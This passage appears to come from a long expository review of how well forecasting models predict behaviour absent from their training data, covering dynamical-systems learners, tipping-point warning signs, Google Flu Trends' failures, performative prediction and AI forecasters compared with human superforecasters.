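Göring and colleagues turn this idea into a general definition. They treat each basin as a separate domain, train a model on runs from some basins and test whether it reproduces the system's long-term behaviour in the others. One measure of error compares how much time the real and modelled systems spend in each part of state space, and another compares the type and location of their attractors. The problem is "strictly learnable" if every available model with zero error in the training basins also has zero error in the unseen ones.

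They proved that the answer depends on which models are available. SINDy, a widely used method, writes the law as a weighted sum of terms from a list that the user supplies, such as x, x² and x³. If the list contains the right terms, one run from one basin is usually enough to determine the law everywhere. One exception is a run that follows the circle x² + y² = 1. On that run x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so SINDy cannot determine its weight from the data.

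The theorem shows that among models flexible enough to represent any smooth law, infinitely many have zero error in the training basin but at least some fixed amount of error in the unseen one, however much data comes from the training basin. It does not imply that training must select one of these models, so Göring and colleagues also ran experiments.

The experiment used the Duffing system, a damped oscillator with two resting points, each with its own basin of starting states that lead to it. Three common kinds of model were trained on four runs from one basin, with the training repeated 50 times for each kind. The models reproduced the training runs but failed to generalise properly to the other basin. Adding more runs from the same basin did not help, but training on runs from both basins quickly did. SINDy, which builds equations from a list of candidate terms, succeeded when the list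 included cubic terms and failed when it did not.

The flexible models could represent both basins. Göring and colleagues took 20 models that already did so and trained them further on one basin only. Error in the other basin rose about 20-fold while error in the training basin hardly changed, so the further training had moved the models away from a correct solution. The researchers also found that networks with typical random starting values nearly always begin with a single resting point, which makes a second one less likely to emerge.

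*Learning Beyond Experience* (Norton, Zhang and Girvan, 2025) reports a much better result on the same system with reservoir computers. A reservoir computer feeds its input into a fixed random network and fits only the weights that turn the network's activity into an output. Trained on ten runs from one basin, a reservoir computer with 75 nodes located the unseen resting point and correctly predicted which starting states would lead there, except near the boundary between the basins.

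The result depended on the range of starting positions and speeds in the training runs. The resting points are about 3.2 units from the centre. When starting positions and speeds ranged up to 10 units from zero, training on one basin worked as well as training on both. When they ranged only up to 4, the reservoir computer predicted a resting point that does not exist. Runs that start far out swing past both resting points before they settle, so they contain information about the region around the unseen basin. In the two-laws example, runs with x above zero can't provide such information about x below zero, because they never cross zero.

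A harder test used a pendulum hanging over three magnets, whose basins of attraction are intricately interwoven. After training on 100 runs that all ended at the same magnet, the reservoir computer predicted the final magnet correctly 67% of the time, compared with 47% for guessing the magnet nearest the pendulum when the forecast began.

Norton and colleagues accept that behaviour in one region does not determine behaviour elsewhere, so some built-in preference must explain their success. They suspect that the fitting method favours simple solutions. Such a preference suits the Duffing system, where one short formula holds everywhere, but it would lead to wrong predictions in a system that followed the spliced rival law.

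These results make precise Landgrebe and Smith's claim that success in training does not guarantee success elsewhere. They also show that predicting behaviour absent from the training data can require little beyond that data, since a list of candidate terms, or a method that happens to favour simple laws, was enough in these cases.

### Learning from thousands of other systems

Useful assumptions can also come from training on other systems. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 published chaotic systems and generated about 20,000 new ones from them. They altered the parameters of two systems at random, let one drive the other, and kept the pair if tests showed the result was chaotic. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and every system derived from them, which gave 9,300 systems absent from the training data.

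Panda is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with 21 million parameters. It receives 512 successive measurements of a new system and predicts the next 128. For longer forecasts, it takes its own predictions as input. It made smaller short-term errors than several general-purpose forecasting models, including a version of Chronos trained on the same chaotic systems as Panda.

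Lai and colleagues varied the number of systems used to train Panda from about 156, with 128 runs each, to 20,000, with one run each, while keeping the total number of measurements constant. Errors on unseen systems fell as the number of training systems rose. Panda also forecast a simulated flame front and fluid flow past a cylinder better than the models it was compared with, although it was trained only on systems with a few variables.

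Short-term error is a poor measure of long forecasts, because chaos makes even a perfect model diverge from the actual run. Researchers therefore also compare long-term statistics. One measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, divides state space into cells and adds up

p × ln(p/q)

over all cells, where p is the share of time the real system spends in a cell and q is the forecast's share. If the real system divides its time equally between two cells and the forecast splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51. A perfect match gives zero.

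Panda's average divergence was better than the retrained Chronos's over 512 steps (3.93 against 4.72) but slightly worse over 3,072 steps (6.14 against 5.93). Both 3,072-step figures varied widely from system to system. Panda's long forecasts tend to flatten out towards the average, as expected of a model that minimises squared error.

*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) presents DynaMix, a model designed specifically for long-term behaviour. It has only about 10,000 parameters and was trained on 34 systems. It combines several small recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next, and uses measurements from the new system to set how much each network contributes. During training, the model runs on its own predictions for several steps before it is corrected with the true values, so it has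 to cope with its own errors.

Given 2,000 measurements from each of 54 unseen systems as context, DynaMix matched the systems' long-term statistics over 10,000 steps better than Panda, Chronos and the other general models. Over the first ten steps, it was about as accurate as the best of those models. Panda had an advantage because its training set included variants of the test systems. In one system, DynaMix also forecast correctly from starting points outside the region covered by the context.

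### Forecasting by copying

Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, noticed that Chronos often forecasts by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest measurements and repeating what followed. They wrote a short program that does only this and tested it on 135 chaotic systems. With 512 measurements as context, the program beat Chronos, DynaMix and four other models on both short-term error and how closely the forecast attractor matched the true one.

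The program also did well on real data. On measurements from electronic circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, compared with 0.111 for Chronos and 0.425 for DynaMix. On simulated turbulence, Moirai was slightly more accurate than the program, and DynaMix reproduced the attractor best. Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, so it must do more than copy.

Copying is the same method as Lorenz's search for analogues. The method fails for the global atmosphere but works here because these systems have few dimensions. Zhang and Gilpin show that the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context and d is the attractor's dimension. If d is 2, halving the distance takes only four times as much context.

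A program that copies from its context cannot produce behaviour missing from that context. Its high scores therefore suggest that many tests of forecasting on "unseen systems" mostly measure how well a model uses a context that already contains the behaviour to be predicted. Zhang and Gilpin recommend testing models on regimes absent from the context.

The training objective can also determine whether a model learns chaotic behaviour. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a very small model in which one parameter, α, controls the type of behaviour. The model settles into a stable alternation between two values when α is below 1 and is chaotic when α is above 1. Fitting α to minimise next-step prediction error gave values below 1, although all 54 test systems were chaotic. Training for long-term behaviour gave a median α of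 about 1.01.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

The hardest forecasts concern a regime that does not yet exist when the data end. At a tipping point, a small change in conditions causes a large and often irreversible change in behaviour. Adding a constant push c to the earlier law gives a simple example:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c.

Suppose x starts at rest at 1 and c falls slowly from zero. The resting point drifts down to about 0.58 and disappears when c reaches −0.385. Then x drops to another resting point near −1.15.

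As c approaches the threshold, x recovers more slowly from small disturbances. It returns to its resting point at a rate of 3x² − 1, which is 2 when c is zero but only 0.19 when c is −0.38. Slower recovery lets random disturbances accumulate, so the variance of x becomes about ten times as large and successive measurements become more correlated. These two changes are the classic warning signs of an approaching threshold.

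They give no information about what lies beyond the threshold. With the same push added, the rival law produces exactly the same warning, because x is still above zero. But after the threshold, x falls without limit instead of stopping near −1.15.

In *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) write that the signs also assume a system that stays near equilibrium, a long record and a simple kind of threshold. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) calls the signs ineffective when conditions change too fast for the system to keep up, or when a random shock knocks it into another basin. The signs can also give false alarms. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) cites earlier work in which similar signals preceded changes that were not catastrophic.

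Sevinchan and colleagues trained a model, TipPFN, on simulated systems that approach three kinds of threshold through a change in conditions. It estimates how far a new system is from its own threshold. It can also use other runs of the same system as examples, with or without a tipping point. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a run that is about to tip as riskier than one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Atlantic overturning circulation is the system of currents that carries warm water north.

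| Test | Rising variance | TipPFN, no examples | TipPFN, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic circulation, simulated, threshold crossed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Atlantic circulation, simulated, conditions change too fast | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Extinction of water fleas | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Thermoacoustic experiment | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

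Most of TipPFN's advantage comes from the examples. Without them, it ranked the fast-changing Atlantic runs worse than chance, because its training had included no tipping of that kind. The method is therefore promising for systems that tip repeatedly, such as laboratory populations. For the real Atlantic circulation, the examples would have to come from simulations, and the forecast would depend on how realistic those are. The simulated tests also favour TipPFN somewhat, because some of the variables it could observe responded directly to the changing conditions, and most rival methods did not receive them.

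Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points*, use a reservoir computer to estimate how a system's stability changes over time, then extrapolate the trend to the point where the system becomes unstable. They report very early predictions on simulated systems and eight real datasets. The method needs a visible trend and assumes the trend will continue.

### Predicting a collapse from safe conditions

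If researchers know which condition is changing, they can give its value to the model directly. Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) tried this in *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, using a simulated food chain in which predators die out once the environment's carrying capacity exceeds 0.99976. They trained models at three safe values, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, then raised the capacity step by step to see when each model would predict a collapse.

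Reservoir computers predicted a collapse in every trial and put the threshold at a capacity of 0.99986 on average. Transformers forecast the safe regimes well for a few Lyapunov times but predicted a collapse in only 38% of trials, at an average capacity of 1.15, which is about 16 times as far beyond the last training value as the true threshold is. In models of a power grid and of light in an optical cavity, reservoir computers again predicted the collapse in every trial, while transformers did so in at most 2% of trials. Panda and a newer version of Chronos, given only a stretch of measurements, did not reliably detect collapses either.

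Zhai and colleagues suggest that a reservoir computer has an advantage because it is itself a dynamical system, whose behaviour shifts smoothly as the supplied condition changes. A transformer computes each step from a window of recent values and may learn only to continue the familiar oscillations. This explanation is tentative, but lack of data cannot account for the transformers' disadvantage, since they had at least 100 times as much as the reservoir computers. Even the reservoir computers could not be expected to predict exactly when a collapse would happen or what state would follow it.

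In many real systems, nobody knows which condition is changing. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, study models that are trained on several versions of a system and learn a number for each version. That number often tracks the hidden condition, yet the models still fail beyond the training range. Trede and colleagues trace this failure partly to a structural mismatch between the models and real systems. A condition in a real system usually affects only a few terms of the governing equations, but the learned number affects almost every term in the model. The learned number also ties the position of a resting point to the speed at which the system approaches it, although the two often vary independently.

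One proposed remedy penalises unnecessary effects and uses separate numbers for position and speed. The penalty allowed a model trained only on versions of the Lorenz system with two resting points to predict the onset of chaos. With separate numbers, models of a chemical oscillator predicted both the start of a cycle and the later return to rest, neither of which had occurred in the training data.

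These predictions assume that the hidden condition enters the law in a simple way and affects few terms. Standard models of epidemics, chemical reactions and competing species satisfy both assumptions. Researchers cannot confirm that a real ecosystem or ocean current does so using only records from before a tipping point, because a law that changes form past that point would have produced the same records.

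## Forecasting human affairs: flu searches and world events

People can change their behavior without crossing any tipping point, for example after reading the news or a forecast about themselves. The signs that a predictor relies on may then no longer mean what they did in the training data. This happened to Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches. The best language models now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, though this task seems even harder.

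### Forty-five terms out of 50 million

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports what share of visits to doctors are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. In 2008, Google began to estimate the same share from searches without the delay. *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, describes the method. For each of 50 million common search queries, Google fitted the line

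ln(I / (1 − I)) = a + b × ln(Q / (1 − Q)),

where I is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the query's share of all searches. The logarithms keep the estimated share between 0 and 1. Google then picked the 45 queries that best matched the CDC's record and combined them into one model, with a reported initial accuracy of 97%.

The CDC's record had only 1,152 data points, which is very few for choosing among 50 million candidate queries. If it had shown only whether flu rose or fell in each of 20 weeks, a query whose popularity rose and fell at random would have had a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching every week. Among 50 million such queries, about 48 would have matched perfectly by luck. The real record was much longer, but flu and many searches both follow the seasons, so each extra week eliminated fewer false matches than it would have if the searches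 varied at random. Google's developers had to remove queries about high school basketball by hand. Americans play it in winter, so searches for it track flu only while flu is also confined to winter.

### A missed pandemic and two years of overestimates

In spring 2009, a new strain of H1N1 flu spread in the United States outside the usual season. Flu Trends did not detect this first wave, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) explain that Google built an updated model in September 2009 with data from the start of the pandemic, and that its estimates for the second wave were better.

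Flu Trends' next failure lasted longer, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. It overshot the actual level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. The following season, its estimates reached more than double the CDC's figures and placed the peak three weeks too late. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

Chance correlations best explain the miss in 2009. A model that partly detects winter will work in every ordinary flu season and fail in a spring pandemic. The problem was missing coverage, since the training data contained no large outbreak outside winter.

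The later overestimates look more like a change in the relation between input and output. One suspected cause is that people searched differently. When flu is in the news, healthy people look it up too, so the same number of searches corresponds to fewer cases. Flu coverage was alarming in the winter of 2012–13, but that cannot explain errors that lasted two years. Earlier scares, including the 2005–06 bird flu scare, also had not caused similar errors.

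Google's changes to its own search engine are a more likely cause. The company reported 86 changes in June and July 2012. In June 2011, about two months before the long run of overestimates, it reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms. By February 2012, it was also showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Someone with a cold might now search for flu treatments because Google suggested it. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with Flu Trends' errors. This evidence is circumstantial, because Google never published the 45 queries.

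### Correcting the estimates with official counts

Flu Trends treated the link between searches and illness as fixed between its occasional updates, although the CDC's counts repeatedly showed that it had changed. Its errors persisted from week to week, so last week's error helped to predict this week's. A crude remedy would have been to rescale each estimate by the latest known error. If Flu Trends had estimated 6% for a week in which the CDC later counted 3%, a new estimate of 8% would be halved to 4%.

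A comparison on data that the models had not been fitted to shows how much such updating helps. The errors are average differences from the CDC's final figures, in percentage points of doctor visits:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC counts and time of year | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with Flu Trends' recent errors | 0.232 |

Official counts alone beat Flu Trends, even when they were three weeks old. But adding the searches to those counts cut the remaining error by a quarter, so the searches contained useful information about flu. Flu Trends failed because it relied on searches without regularly checking them against official counts. Updating works here because official counts arrive within weeks and the relation between searches and flu usually changes more slowly than that. It would not have revealed a sudden change in the week it happened.

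### Predictions that change their object

Google altered people's searches for commercial reasons, not to forecast flu. In other cases, the forecast itself alters the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. One of its examples is a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

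Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model with parameters θ as its average loss on D(θ), the distribution of data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

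Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how strongly people react. Imagine a walk-in clinic that publishes a forecast of Monday's patients, and people who can wait stay away if the forecast is high. Suppose that

patients = 120 − 0.5 × forecast,

and that the clinic's new forecast each week is the number who came the week before. Starting from 120, the forecasts are 120, 60, 90, 75, 82.5 and so on, approaching 80. At 80, exactly 80 patients come. Each round halves the distance from the stable forecast.

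If people react three times as strongly, the number of patients is 120 − 1.5 × forecast. A forecast of 48 is still stable, but retraining now moves other forecasts away from it. A clinic that starts close to it, at 50, will then forecast 45, 52.5, 41, 58, 33, 71, 14 and 99. More data from each Monday would not help, since the clinic already knows exactly how many people came.

Smaller steps would help. If the clinic moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest count, it goes from 50 to 47.5 to 48.1 and settles at 48. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim, which penalizes large jumps between one model and the next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning methods converges to stability.

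A stable model can still be a bad one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Even when the stable model is reasonable, a forecaster may gain by distorting its forecasts. Suppose the chance of default in the bank example is 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. A forecast of 75% is stable, because 75% of the applicants then default, and its average squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% is wrong, because only 76.7% default, yet its squared error is slightly lower, at 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast pushes more people into default, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A bank that rewarded its model purely for accuracy would therefore favour the forecast that causes more of its customers to default.

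Medical predictions can also be accurate but harmful. Suppose a hospital treats everyone with a certain cancer, and 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, compared with 80% of the others. A model learns these rates, and doctors decide to spare patients the treatment if their predicted chance of survival is below 50%. Without treatment, only 10% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, so 20 more of every 100 die.

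The usual checks would make the model look better than before. One common measure is the chance that it gives a random survivor a higher prediction than a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two tumour groups are equal in size, this rises from 0.75 to 0.85, because the doctors' decision has widened the gap in survival between them. Retraining would lower the prediction for fast-growing tumours to 10%, which is right for untreated patients and would seem to confirm the decision not to treat them. The data no longer contain any treated patients of this kind, so they can't reveal the mistake, but a trial that assigned treatment at random would.

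### Forecasting an event that happens once

Flu returns every year, but a particular election or ceasefire negotiation happens only once, so forecasters can't collect a sample of its repeated outcomes. They can still collect forecasting questions about many different events, each pairing the evidence available at the time with what happened later. LightningRod, a company that develops forecasting systems, trained a model on 100,000 such questions. The events differ, but some relations between evidence and outcome recur. For example, official deadlines often slip, and most proposed laws fail.

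Leading systems combine several language models with a search engine. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one by the company Cassi AI, which works roughly like this:

1. The system breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves recent news and data, and discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
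3. Several models each reason about the evidence and give a probability.
4. Another model examines their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

Forecasters often start from a comparison class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. If 6 of 40 governments in a similar position fell within three months, a forecaster might start at 15% and adjust for the latest news. Choosing the class again means assuming which differences between cases matter, and a different choice may give a very different starting point.

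Combining forecasts helps even if none of the models is especially good. Suppose three models put the probability of an event at 50%, 70% and 90%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The squared error of their average forecast, 70%, is 0.09. The squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the models' average squared error, and the gain is greater the more the models disagree. But averaging does not remove a mistake that all the models share.

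Contests need a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. One is the Brier score, which researchers also used for record heat. If an event's true chance is p and the forecaster gives it probability q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right is unavoidable error. The second is zero only if q equals p. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 100% has 0.30.

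### AI systems against the best human forecasters

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Its index gives 100 to a forecaster who is always certain and right, and 50 to one who always answers 50% (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). This fits the formula 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. By October 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

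The comparison has a serious weakness, which the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the AI systems answer new ones, so a statistical adjustment must correct for differences in difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but these objections are sound.

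It is also unclear how much of the AI systems' skill is their own. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. One older model, GPT-4.5, was given the market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had beaten those prices by more than luck could explain. A tie between people and machines on these questions may therefore mean only that both came close to the market price.

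Contests that compare AI systems with current human forecasts avoid the problem of an old baseline. In the Metaculus Cup, held several times a year by the forecasting platform Metaculus, people and AI systems answer the same questions. A system from the startup Mantic came eighth in summer 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from Preseen came third in spring 2026. An AI system won the cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). On 20 August, before that contest ended, de Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places, including first, and people in second and third.

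A Cup is too short to prove that its winner is the best forecaster. The 2025 contest had just 60 questions, and many contestants are amateurs who answer only a few of them. The rise from eighth to third to first is better evidence than the victory.

Metaculus separately compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten leading bots. It scores them by the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how far the professionals were ahead, in points per question:

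| Season | Professionals' lead |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

A 20-point lead means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, while a 0.26-point lead is a difference of only about a quarter of one percent. A lead that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, so either team could have a modest real advantage, but not one close to the gap of a year earlier.

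The tie depends on picking good bots and combining them. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. A bot won the Cup, but in this comparison professionals took the top four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

### What the contests say about new situations

None of these events had happened when the systems' training ended, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Retrieval supplied the new facts, and the systems judged them using what they had learned from other cases. This shows that a predictor can handle human affairs without having seen the same situation before. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, doubted a year earlier that language models were the right tool for forecasting, but has since changed his mind.

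The results do not show that human affairs are highly predictable. An index of 68.9 is far below 100, although part of the shortfall is due to chance, which no forecaster could remove. People also cope with imperfect models, as Simon argued about hurricanes. The contests have not overturned Landgrebe and Smith's doubts about predicting the price of oil either. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system predicted the US central bank's interest-rate decisions only as well as the market did. The system's explanations cited market prices as an important source.

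Most contest questions are also settled within months. The spring questions in Metaculus's comparison all concerned events between January and May 2026. Testing a ten-year forecast takes ten years, by which time the system that made it will be obsolete. Over a long period, an early surprise can change which later questions make sense, and new institutions or technologies can end relationships that held in past cases.

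Average scores are a particularly poor test of how well someone forecasts rare upheavals. By the formula above, giving a probability of zero to events that have a 5% chance adds only 0.05² = 0.0025 to the expected squared error, one hundredth of the error from answering 50% to everything. A forecaster could ignore every possible coup, crash and pandemic with almost no effect on their average score in a season when none occurred.

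Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. That surprise alone proves little, because events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated underestimates are stronger evidence that past rates of progress had become a bad guide.

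Decision-makers usually want to know what will happen if they take a particular action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, according to Alexander. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. If one party tends to win elections during recessions, its victory predicts a weak economy without causing one. Researchers at the institute plan to study the difference between prediction and causation in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. Real events can't be replayed this way, though randomised trials can answer some of the same questions.

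A forecast made in a contest has almost no effect on the event, because hardly anyone acts on it. A forecast that governments, banks and voters consult could prevent a crisis or start one. If a trusted system gives a bank a 30% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make failure much more likely than that. If regulators step in first, the bank survives and the same forecast looks too high. Records of forecasts that nobody acted on contain no examples of either reaction. Widespread use of AI forecasts could also make market prices less informative, and some systems rely on those prices. Traders who copy an AI system that copies the market add no new information, so an error in the price could last longer and look like agreement among independent forecasters.
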